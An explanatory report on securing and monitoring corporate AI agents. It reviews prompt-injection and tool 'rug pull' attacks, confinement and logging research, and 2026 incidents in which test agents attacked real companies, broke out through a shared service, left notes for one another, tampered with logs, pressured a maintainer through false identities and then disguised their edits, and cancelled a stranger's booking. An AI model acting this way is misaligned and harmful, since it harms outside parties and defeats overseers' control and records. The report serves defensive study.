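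A component can also change after approval. In a "rug pull", the operator of a tool server changes it once people trust it. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool whose description changes after the third use to include instructions to read configuration files and retrieve keys. A check at start-up would miss this, so the harness has to compare the description with the approved one whenever the server sends it.

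Refusing the whole component is the safest response to an unannounced change, but it can stop useful work. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains the ability to write in an update. It recommends blocking the new action until the connector's owner has reviewed it, so that the existing functions keep working. Strict approval also delays security fixes, so a company that takes a month to review updates may be running components with known flaws for most of that time.

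Hashes work only for files the company can see. The operator of a hosted tool can change its code without changing its name or description, so the company has to rely mainly on limiting what the tool can receive and do.

### The AgentBound study

Many tool servers run as ordinary programs on the user's computer, with all of the user's access. Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound to confine servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network, in a vocabulary based on Android's app permissions. An enforcement engine runs the unmodified server in a container that starts with no privileges. The engine grants only the access that the manifest declares and the user has approved for specific resources, such as one folder or one web address.

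The researchers tested whether language models could write these manifests. They generated manifests for 296 of the most popular servers in a public directory, at a total cost of $99.25. According to the manifests, 83.1% of the servers needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, which suggests that many servers have two of the capabilities needed for data theft.

The researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers and report that 80.9% were correct. That figure is based on only 17 acceptances and four rejections, because about three quarters of the developers didn't reply and a few were still discussing the matter.

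Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries, or 96.4%. That percentage makes the method look better than it is, because a typical server needs only about three of the 17 capabilities, so a blank manifest would agree on roughly four entries in five. The results for whole manifests are more informative, with 28 of the 48 matching exactly and 20 needing a correction. Of the 29 errors, 23 were missing capabilities, which would stop a server from doing legitimate work but wouldn't give it extra access.

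To test the enforcement engine, Bühler and colleagues wrote a malicious server that tried to steal a private login key. Without confinement, it succeeded. When the engine blocked network access, the server could read the key but not send it. When the engine also restricted file access, the server couldn't read the key. They also ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The engine blocked all nine attacks that tried to go beyond the policy.

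Attacks that stayed within the policy got through. One server offered a tool for telling the time, but the tool's description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a separate, legitimate tool. The transfers went through a permitted service, so the engine allowed them. The forged account number on invoice 8841 exploits the same gap, which only a check on the payment itself can close.

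Confinement added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's start-up time and an average of less than a millisecond to each operation. A model takes far longer to produce its next step, so this delay is a poor reason to leave tool servers unconfined.

The guarantee depends on Docker and the Linux kernel, and the container can't confine a server that someone else hosts. Consent is another weak point. In the experiments, one tester approved the permissions, but busy users may approve whatever a server requests. A company could avoid this by setting the permissions in a central profile.

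### Boundaries marked inside the prompt

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) puts most of its controls in the prompt, where the model can read them. It wraps each user request and tool result in tags that identify its origin. It also adds instructions telling the model to treat the tagged content as untrusted, along with company policies such as a ban on sending email. A hash for each input lets software detect later changes. One control works outside the prompt. A "behavior certificate" lists the tools, files and commands an agent may use, and code checks the agent's actions against it.

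Neelou and colleagues apply the framework to an invoice assistant much like Alice's. An attacker hides an instruction in an invoice, and the assistant replaces the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. The tags mark the invoice as external, the model's instructions warn about it, and a policy requires a person to confirm bank details. The certificate gives the assistant read-only access, so it can't schedule a payment.

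If the model follows the hidden instruction anyway, the certificate is the only remaining boundary, and only if the agent can't run code that avoids the check. The policy on human confirmation is a sentence in the prompt, so the model can ignore it. The hash doesn't help either, because a malicious invoice that arrives unaltered has a valid hash.

The framework's designers acknowledge that models may misinterpret the defences or comply only partly, that small models may not reason well enough to use them, and that some attacks on models that process images and sound could bypass them. They write that the in-prompt defences significantly reduce the success of attacks, but give no measurements. They defend the approach mainly on practical grounds, objecting that many alternatives cause delays or require developers to restructure the application, especially designs that divide work between a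 trusted model and an isolated one. That criticism of those designs is fair, but it applies much less to AgentBound, which leaves the servers unchanged and adds little delay.

AgentBound can guarantee that a tool server won't reach a file or address outside its policy, as long as the container isn't breached. It can't influence actions the policy allows. Tags and warnings guarantee nothing, but they may help with those actions. For example, a model told that an invoice is external may be more likely to question a new account number. OpenAI's guide has a workable rule for combining the two kinds of control: advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not occur automatically. Even if Alice's company tags every invoice, the payment system still has to compare the account numbers.

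## Visibility: knowing what runs and proving what happened

Boundaries do not constrain agents run outside them or block harmful actions that the rules permit. The operator must therefore also know which agents exist, notice misbehaviour in time to act, and be able to reconstruct what each agent did and on whose behalf.

A company can do one of these well and still fail at the others. Alice's company could register every agent and still not notice that the invoice agent has begun paying the wrong supplier. It could stop a misbehaving agent within a minute but delete the monitoring data a day later, leaving an auditor nothing to examine. Or it could keep every record for seven years without anyone reading them until a supplier complains. Familusi and colleagues separate live monitoring from evidence for this reason. Both can use the same data, but they have different readers, and evidence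 needs to be more complete. A monitor that misses one event in a hundred may still raise the alarm, but an investigator may need the missing event.

The registry, the monitoring and the evidence also need different tests. To test the registry, the company can start a harmless unregistered agent and time how long it takes someone to ask about it. To test the monitoring, it can have the invoice agent do something permitted but unusual, such as reading 300 purchase orders for one invoice. To test the evidence, it can ask someone who had no part in a six-month-old payment to give a full account of it from the records.

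### Finding agents that nobody registered

A registry contains only the agents someone has entered. Item DIS-07 of *Agent Baseline* therefore calls for automatically comparing the registry with evidence from other systems, though each kind of evidence has gaps.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Code repositories | Agent definitions, tool lists and skill files that developers have saved there | Anything that exists only on a laptop |
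| Devices | Installed agent products, their settings and running programs | Agents that a vendor hosts |
| Cloud accounts | Servers and model services that the company pays for | Services that an employee pays for personally |
| Identity systems | Access that employees have granted to outside applications | Agents that work in a browser under someone's login |
| Network traffic | Connections to model providers | Models that run on the laptop itself, and laptops outside the office network |

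Comparing the registry with the agents that are running can reveal several kinds of mismatch. If a running agent has no registry record, the company has to assign it an owner or remove it. A record without a running agent may mean that keys are still valid for an agent nobody uses. If an agent's tools have changed since its approval, the approval no longer covers what the agent can do.

Ordinary software inventories are poor at finding agents defined by a text file because they typically list installed programs. Suppose a colleague of Alice's writes a page of directions for chasing late deliveries and saves it in the skills folder of an agent product that the company has already approved. No installer runs, and the product keeps its name and version, but it now does a new job, perhaps with access to the colleague's mailbox. Familusi and colleagues recommend giving existing discovery tools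 the locations from which each agent product loads its components, so that the tools can recognise a skill file by its folder. They also want discovery to continue while agents run, since a user can connect a new model or tool without installing anything.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested how well a program on the device can find unapproved agents. They argue that behaviour alone can't identify an agent, because a program that installs software packages also runs commands while connected to an outside server. Their test therefore included "behavioural twins", the same programs connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin, but their detector flagged none, because it also checks whether the remote service is a known model provider and looks at settings, installed software and the history of what has run. The detector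 found each of 12 synthetic agents in most of the five repetitions.

Its main weakness is that it scans only once an hour, and a single scan had only about a one-in-three chance of catching an agent that works intermittently. If scans are independent, eight in a row would miss such an agent about 4% of the time, so the company would usually find it within a working day. An agent that runs once for a minute would probably go unnoticed. The researchers used one Windows computer, so the results are a better guide to which evidence is useful than to how many agents a real company would find.

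Employees may also hide what they use. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global survey in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI. Their detector shows the user a notice to acknowledge, without reading the content of anyone's work or blocking anything. Familusi and colleagues rely more on incentives, giving credentials and approved connections only to registered agents. This gives people a good reason to register an agent, but only if they can't lend it their own login.

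### Monitoring against rules and baselines

Once the company knows about an agent, it can monitor the agent's behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using rules or behavioural baselines to trigger alerts or pauses. A rule specifies a fixed condition, such as the attachment reader trying to open an internet connection. A behavioural baseline describes what the agent normally does, based on earlier runs. If the invoice agent usually reads two or three purchase orders per invoice, a run in which it reads 300 stands out even if no rule covers it.

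Rules are easy to explain and test, but they catch only what someone thought of in advance. A baseline of the agent's normal behaviour can catch problems no one anticipated, but it also raises false alarms when the work changes for good reasons, such as at the end of the financial year. If the agent was already misbehaving when the company built the baseline, the misbehaviour counts as normal.

Both have trouble with an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a manager asks the invoice agent to reduce the number of unmatched invoices. The agent starts matching each doubtful invoice to any open purchase order from the same supplier with enough money left on it. It stays within its permissions when it reads records and prepares payments, and the payments go to real suppliers and are within every limit. To a reviewer, any one of these matches will look ordinary, or perhaps slightly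 careless. The problem becomes visible only across many invoices, when the goods billed no longer correspond to the goods ordered. For this reason, Familusi and colleagues call misalignment the hardest cause of harm to catch, and they want monitoring to compare the whole run with its purpose.

Comparing groups of runs can help when nobody knows what to look for. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that breaks runs into single actions, summarises each one without the details of the task, and shows which kinds of action are unusually common in one group. One example is coding agents that found the correct answer to a test in the project's saved history and copied it. Alice's company could compare runs from before and after a model update, or runs in Dublin with runs in Lyon. A person still has to decide whether a difference is a problem.

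### How often the monitors are right

Detection results published for 2026 are less impressive given how rare misbehaviour is. *StepShield* (2026) compared several methods for detecting rogue agents. Rules that match fixed patterns caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, which makes them useless in practice. A language model acting as a judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones.

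In the test data, 8.1% of runs were rogue, and about 60% of the judge's alerts were correct. *StepShield* treats 8.1% as a realistic rate, but it seems far too high for an invoice agent. The share of correct alerts falls quickly as misbehaviour becomes rarer. The table applies the judge's error rates to 10,000 runs.

| Share of runs that are rogue | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
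|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 773 | 515 | 60% |
| 2% | 191 | 549 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 559 | 1.7% |

In the last row, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each alert would need about 47 hours to find ten bad runs. That may be worth it if each run can move 5,000 euros, but with more than 50 false alerts for every real one, the reviewer may stop reading carefully, as people do with approval prompts.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. The paper also tested its own detectors at lower rates. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a random hijacked session above a random normal one 87.9% of the time. But when 2% of sessions were hijacked, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every correct one.

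Their detectors also transferred badly. None of those trained on one set of agent sessions beat chance on a second set, although one kind was almost perfect when trained and tested on the second set. A company should therefore be wary of a vendor's accuracy figure, because its own agents use different tools from those in the vendor's tests. AlignmentCheck, a ready-made monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.930 on the second set. But with a freely available model behind it, fewer than one alert in ten would be correct at a 2% attack rate.

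Abbasi and colleagues scored each session after it finished, and their simulated attackers did not try to avoid detection. Detection after a run is too late if the agent has already sent money, but it may still be in time for Alice's agent, which only prepares payments that a person releases later.

Agents may also report success when they have failed, and model judges are much worse at catching this. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that when the best judge flagged a tenth of all runs, it found 13% of the false successes, compared with about 10% for random selection. A detector trained for the purpose found 72%, and half of its alerts were correct. Many tasks allow a simpler check. If the agent reports that it has prepared a payment, software can check whether the payment is in the payment system.

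These error rates suggest using model-based monitors to choose which runs people review first, and using fixed checks wherever the correct outcome is known.

### What a record must contain

To reconstruct an action, an investigator needs a record of the initiating principal, the agent, the run, the task and the agent's authority. The record must also include the policy decision, the action the agent requested, the action the system carried out, and the result. No single system holds all of this information, so the record of a payment, for example, consists of entries from several systems that share a run identifier.

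Suppose Alice asks the agent to handle invoice 8841, and everything goes well.

| Time | Written by | Entry | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Agent platform | Alice starts run R-2207 of agent 0417, version 12, for invoice 8841 | Principal, agent, run, task |
| 10:00:01 | Authorization server | R-2207 may read invoice 8841 and prepare one payment of up to 1,200 euros until 10:15 | Authority |
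| 10:01:40 | Agent platform | In R-2207, the attachment reader returns supplier 310 and 1,200 euros, with a hash of the file | Input |
| 10:02:10 | Harness | In R-2207, the model requests a payment of 1,200 euros to supplier 310 | Requested action |
| 10:02:10 | Policy check | Request from R-2207 allowed under version 7 of the payment rules | Policy decision |
| 10:02:11 | Payment system | Draft P-5590 created for R-2207, 1,200 euros to the account on record | Executed action |
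| 10:20:45 | Payment system | Alice approves P-5590 with her security key | Approval |
| Next day | Bank | Transfer for P-5590 completed | Result |

Now suppose the payment system logs only the service account. Its entry at 10:02:11 becomes "finance-service created draft P-5590, 1,200 euros". Only the time and the amount now connect the other entries to the payment. If a colleague's run prepares another payment of 1,200 euros in the same minute, or the clocks of two systems differ by a few seconds, the investigator has to guess which entries belong to the payment.

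This matters most when the payment turns out to be fraudulent. The company then can't reliably find the attachment that led to it or the other payments from the same run. It also can't show that the agent prepared the payment, because other programs use the account. One missing field has broken the trace, although every other system worked correctly. The remedy is to send the run identifier with each request and have the payment system store it. Where an older system can't do that, Familusi and colleagues want the record to mark the gap instead of appearing complete.

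Logs need separate entries for requested and executed actions because a system may approve an action that never happens. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested Oathpost, a system that decides on agents' tool calls and records each decision. Under deliberately induced faults, Oathpost recorded 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the requesting software had stopped waiting. An auditor who read that log as a list of completed actions would be wrong about many of them.

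Draft standards require less. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft since adopted by one of its working groups, requires seven fields: the agent, the user, the resource, the requested action with its decision, a timestamp with an identifier that links related entries, the risk assessment, and any later revocation. The list doesn't include the executed action or the result. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adds that the working group's version doesn't require the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. An entry could record "prepare payment, allowed" without the amount or payee and still meet this minimum.

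The agent's inputs matter too, because a planted instruction arrives through one of them. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) calls for a record of where each important input came from, when the agent retrieved it, and whether it influenced a decision. The origin and time are easy to log, but influence is much harder to establish, so in practice an investigator will have a list of inputs that may have influenced the decision.

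### Signed logs with missing entries

Signatures and hash chains can reveal later changes to a log. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. But if the newest entries are missing, the rest of the chain still passes verification.

Shaw deliberately caused this failure by setting a database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, then crashing it. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that had already been sent to the requesting software, and every chain still passed verification. With the safer setting, Shaw found no missing decisions in 70 runs covering 13 kinds of fault. The system saves the record before it answers, and doesn't answer if it can't save the record.

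Saving first took about 45% of the server's time for each decision, and one customer's log could sustain roughly 58 decisions a second on a laptop. That would seriously limit a very busy service but hardly affect an agent that acts every 10 seconds. Oathpost's behavior when no decision arrives is more important. By default, it lets the action run and notes the gap, so a company that wants to block payments without a record has to choose the stricter setting.

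A log can also be wrong from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness, then made the harness falsify its records in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a made-up sentence. The chain verified all 28 times because it protects whatever the harness writes, even if the record is false.

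Software that isn't designed to deceive can also keep incomplete records. Without any interference from the researchers, SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, left rejected model replies out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in those records indicated that anything was missing. In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote the record.

Careful reading often fails to reveal that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, and one of the better model readers recognised 49% of the altered copies. Panels of three people recognised 37%. Comparing a record with a second one, which the test environment kept outside the harness, was far more effective. It revealed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

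For the invoice agent, the payment system can keep the second record, which the company would compare with the harness's log. If a payment is missing from the harness's log, either the agent acted without a record or someone else used its account. A payment that appears only in the harness's log never took place. A separate draft posted with the IETF would extend this by having every participant in a run write its own records and pass on the context that links them.

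Zhao uses an invented firm to work out what an auditor can conclude from such records. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four. The auditor can't tell who sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account. One confirmed external email without approval would disprove the firm's claim, but to prove it, the firm needs records that would have revealed any unapproved email, and the agent's own log can't provide that evidence.

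The same applies if Alice's company claims that a person approved every payment in March. The bank's list of transfers shows the payments made, and the payment system's approvals show who released them. If an hour of approval records is missing, the company can't prove its claim for payments made in that hour, even if nobody did anything wrong.

An agent must not be able to write to its own log, because it could erase evidence or, while following a planted instruction, add a false entry such as an approval that Alice never gave. The harness should send entries to a separate store that accepts new ones but doesn't allow changes or deletions, and code that the agent runs should have no route to that store. The agent can still supply an explanation of what it did, as long as the record labels it as the agent's own account. A tester can check this by running code inside the sandbox that tries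 to add, change and delete an entry. A coding agent that runs under a developer's account will often fail this test, because its log is among the files the developer can edit.

### How much to record and keep

Full agent logs grow quickly because the harness resends the model's earlier work at each step. If a run has 100 steps and the model's input grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, storing the whole input each time takes about 5 million tokens, or roughly 20 megabytes of mostly repeated text. Storing each new piece once takes a fiftieth of that. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend storage-efficient methods of this kind, and warn that agents' logs are often so repetitive and loosely structured that useful signals are hard to extract.

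Storage is cheap, but the privacy risk is more serious. Prompts and tool results can contain passwords, customers' personal data and company secrets. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log may hold all of this in one place, which makes it a valuable target. The log at Alice's company would contain every supplier's prices and bank details, and everything Alice typed. Encrypting sensitive fields and limiting who may read them reduces the risk. For many purposes, a hash of an invoice is enough to show which file the agent read, if the company keeps the invoice itself somewhere safer.

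The baselines differ on how much content to collect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call for comprehensive logs and for monitoring of prompts, tool calls, memory, decisions and the agent's internal reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and calls for developers to log the plans an agent rejected. Familusi and colleagues would collect only the content that an investigation needs, and redact sensitive values.

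Internal reasoning here mostly means the text a model writes while working out what to do. If the invoice agent writes that any purchase order with enough money left will do, a reviewer can spot the wrong goal long before it shows up in the payments. But this text is more output from the same model, and it may not describe what actually led to the action. The agencies warn that agents may misrepresent their actions. In its concept paper, NIST asks how agents can log their "actions and intent" in a tamper-proof way. A tamper-proof log would preserve the stated intent even if it was false.

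The agencies do suggest one way to use an agent's reasoning even if it isn't truthful, which is to flag differences between the agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. If the reasoning is about invoice 8841 but the agent opens the payroll file, someone should investigate, whichever of the two is misleading. The reviewer learns much less when the reasoning and the action agree.

Treating monitoring and storage as separate decisions resolves much of the disagreement. Software can check the reasoning during a run without keeping it, and the company can save the full text only for runs that raise an alert. But some incidents are discovered late. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. The government agency Services Australia was not notified until 10 September, 84 days later. A company that deleted unflagged content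 after 30 days would have had none left to examine.

Goli argues that agents that can move money should meet a higher standard of evidence than ones that summarise public documents. On that basis, Alice's company could keep the short entries in the trace for as long as it keeps its accounting records, and the prompts and reasoning for perhaps six months with much tighter access. Keeping everything indefinitely would be hard to justify in Europe, where data protection law limits how long a company may hold personal data it no longer needs. If the company has to cut further, it should delete the reasoning before the actions, because only the actions can be checked against a second record, the one in the payment system.

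## What incidents and tests show about the requirements

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or companies on the internet. The agents were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. Few companies will run an agent under such conditions, but the testers published enough detail for readers to work out which requirements the testers had missed and whether meeting them would have helped.

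### Agents that used the access they had

AISI's testers gave their agents internet access, mainly so that the agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

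In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI adds that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

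No agent escaped the sandbox or tried to. The missing requirement was a limit on outbound network traffic. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to evaluations of this kind. A list of approved addresses might not have been enough, because a site that offers tools for download may also let visitors post code and messages. A proxy that allowed downloads but blocked posts would have stopped the attempt on the open-source project.

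The agents' activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Faster shutdown would have changed very little, but monitoring designed for the evaluation might have revealed the activity days earlier. One agent had also left accounts and instructions on a public site, which later agents found and used, so ending its run would not have stopped it from influencing them.

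Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents in exercises built by an outside partner. The prompts stated that the agent had no internet access, but the connection was open and neither company had noticed.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic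 could reach two of the three victims, and neither had detected anything.

This is the clearest case for a baseline requirement. Before each evaluation, someone could have tried to contact an outside address from inside the environment to confirm that it was blocked, which takes about a minute. Anthropic later added a fourth incident, from January, and believes none of the four would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor runs live.

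Anthropic has concluded that Mythos 5 interpreted signs of the real internet in a biased way. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the environment was real barely changed the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

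A closed connection stops a model whether it is confused or reckless, but the difference matters more for monitoring. Anthropic found that its new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour when the company tested them on these incidents. A company that uses one model to supervise another should therefore give the supervisor some evidence that the agent didn't write, such as a record of the addresses the agent contacted.

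### Agents that broke through a limit

OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet, but they could reach a shared service that supplied software packages and had internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents exploited flaws in the service to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their exercises. OpenAI reports in its technical account that they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets there and downloaded four private code repositories.

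Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this a containment failure. He calls AISI's case an authority failure, because the agents could do more than their task authorised without defeating any control. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, but one incident can involve both failures. For example, Anthropic's agents went through an open connection and then broke into companies that had not given them access.

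OpenAI's case also began with access the agents already had. In May they started leaving notes for one another in the package service, without exploiting a flaw, by using a credential OpenAI had given to all of them. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents involved between 7 and 13 July at about 1,200, all in separate sandboxes. Separate sandboxes don't isolate runs if every run can write to the same place. A tester could have found the gap by leaving a marked file in one run and looking for it from another.

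OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the shared notes, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings down the package service, and OpenAI takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
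| 7 July | Security evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access through another flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation and connect the two cases |

The alert on 27 June worked, and the responders correctly traced it to the evaluation, but they had no predetermined rule for when to stop. If they had stopped the evaluation and not restarted it until someone understood the notes, the intrusion two weeks later probably would not have happened. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

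This incident would have been harder to prevent than Anthropic's. A simple attempt to contact an outside address would have failed, so a tester might have approved the environment. A better test would have covered every service the agents could reach and whatever those services could reach in turn, but even that might have missed a flaw nobody knew about. OpenAI concludes that each security objective needs several independent controls, so that one unknown flaw isn't enough to defeat it. It has added a second layer of network restrictions outside the sandbox and is isolating or replacing the shared services.

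Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs while trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is decent evidence for keeping logs where the agent can't write to them, particularly since these agents were good at getting into places they weren't supposed to reach.

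Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's agents, so it had to rely on its own defences. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's detection system, which uses language models to sort security signals, picked up the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. Safety filters on commercial models blocked this work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used a model on its own servers. A company that plans to investigate incidents with AI should test beforehand whether its chosen model will do the work.

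The disclosure also shows a limit of identity requirements. Hugging Face could tell that an agent system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. The two companies made the connection only when OpenAI found stolen credentials and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced. A registry helps an operator trace its own agents, but an agent that breaks into another company will not present its registered identity there.

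### Tasks that nobody had bounded

Potrec of Keycard, a contributor to *Agent Baseline*, applied its six outcomes to these incidents. He argues that the surrounding systems should have applied the exercise's scope to each action. But none of Anthropic's prompts stated which systems were in scope. Telling an agent to "capture the flag" without saying where sets an unbounded task, and Potrec concedes that a baseline would faithfully enforce it. He writes, "Every control inherits the vagueness above it." His concession also applies to Keycard's own product.

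Potrec is right that checks can miss a scope that someone has set wrongly. If Alice's manager authorises payments to the wrong supplier, every check can pass. But he may concede too much about a scope that nobody has set. Under the intersection rule, an agent whose task lists no permitted targets is not allowed to attack anything, so the exercise fails, someone complains, and the missing scope is discovered. A vague task becomes unlimited only if the system treats a missing scope as permission.

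A second kind of bad specification in the incidents was a task that was impossible or looked impossible. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the exercise. The mistake can't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because they also did so in runs where they had the instructions they needed. At OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes during the incident.

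Many of OpenAI's agents already had the correct flag. They had read that the scoring system also checked how an agent had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, in many cases for days, to make their answers look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scoring system did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

Access rules cannot determine whether a task is possible. Ordinary companies assign impossible tasks too, such as matching every invoice to a purchase order when some invoices have none. An agent given such a task needs a permitted way to report failure. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution. It also asks them to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the agent has no internet access may be false.

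Clear instructions help prevent unauthorised attacks. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that its production harness and instructions could cut the tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. But these results don't make instructions a substitute for a boundary. In Anthropic's replication of an exercise that could not be solved within its scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models misbehaved about 30% of the time.

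### The gym waiting list

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the everyday case that drew the most attention in August 2026. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved places months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it discovered that one customer could cancel another's place, and it cancelled a stranger's.

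Requirements for agents don't replace ordinary security in the services they use. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the gym's software checked who could book a class or join a queue, but not who could remove someone from one. That check would have protected the stranger from any agent or person who found the gap. The user whose assistant removed the stranger couldn't have added it, and the gym had no way to impose baseline requirements on the assistant.

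ASD (2026) responded with a notice pointing out that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the agency advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agency also recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may affect other users.

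The first piece of advice would not have helped, because booking a gym class is a very low-risk task. The harm came from the agent's choice of action, which nobody could have predicted from the task. Approval would have helped if the assistant had asked whether to remove another customer, but a request to "update the waiting list" would probably have been approved. A company that classifies its agents by task should therefore also classify the actions they can take, and treat any change to another person's records as high-impact.

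### Penetration tests on two commercial products

Incidents reveal only the weaknesses that an agent or attacker happened to find, whereas in a penetration test, security staff look for weaknesses deliberately. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two penetration tests that IBM Research carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products. The researchers wanted to know whether stricter development and review had made such products safer than open-source agents, but the products had similar weaknesses.

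The first product diagnosed reported software bugs and proposed fixes, starting when a developer tagged a bug report. Anyone allowed to file a report could include instructions that were invisible on the web page but that the agent would read. An outsider could use these instructions to influence the proposed fix and to run commands on the machine that hosted the agent. From that machine, the testers could reach stored copies of other customers' code.

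The second product let users build their own agents, and its environment ran whatever code they supplied. The environment did not restrict outgoing connections, held sensitive internal information, and kept files that later sessions could read. When the testers asked for code that would open a connection to an outside machine, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway.

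The testers then asked the development teams which protections they had relied on.

| Protection | What the team assumed | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| User approval | A developer who tags a report consents to everything the agent does | The developer couldn't see the hidden instructions |
| Lists of permitted and banned commands | Permitted commands are harmless | Some permitted commands could start other programs |
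| Existing cloud security | Monitoring would notice an attack | The activity came from a trusted internal service |

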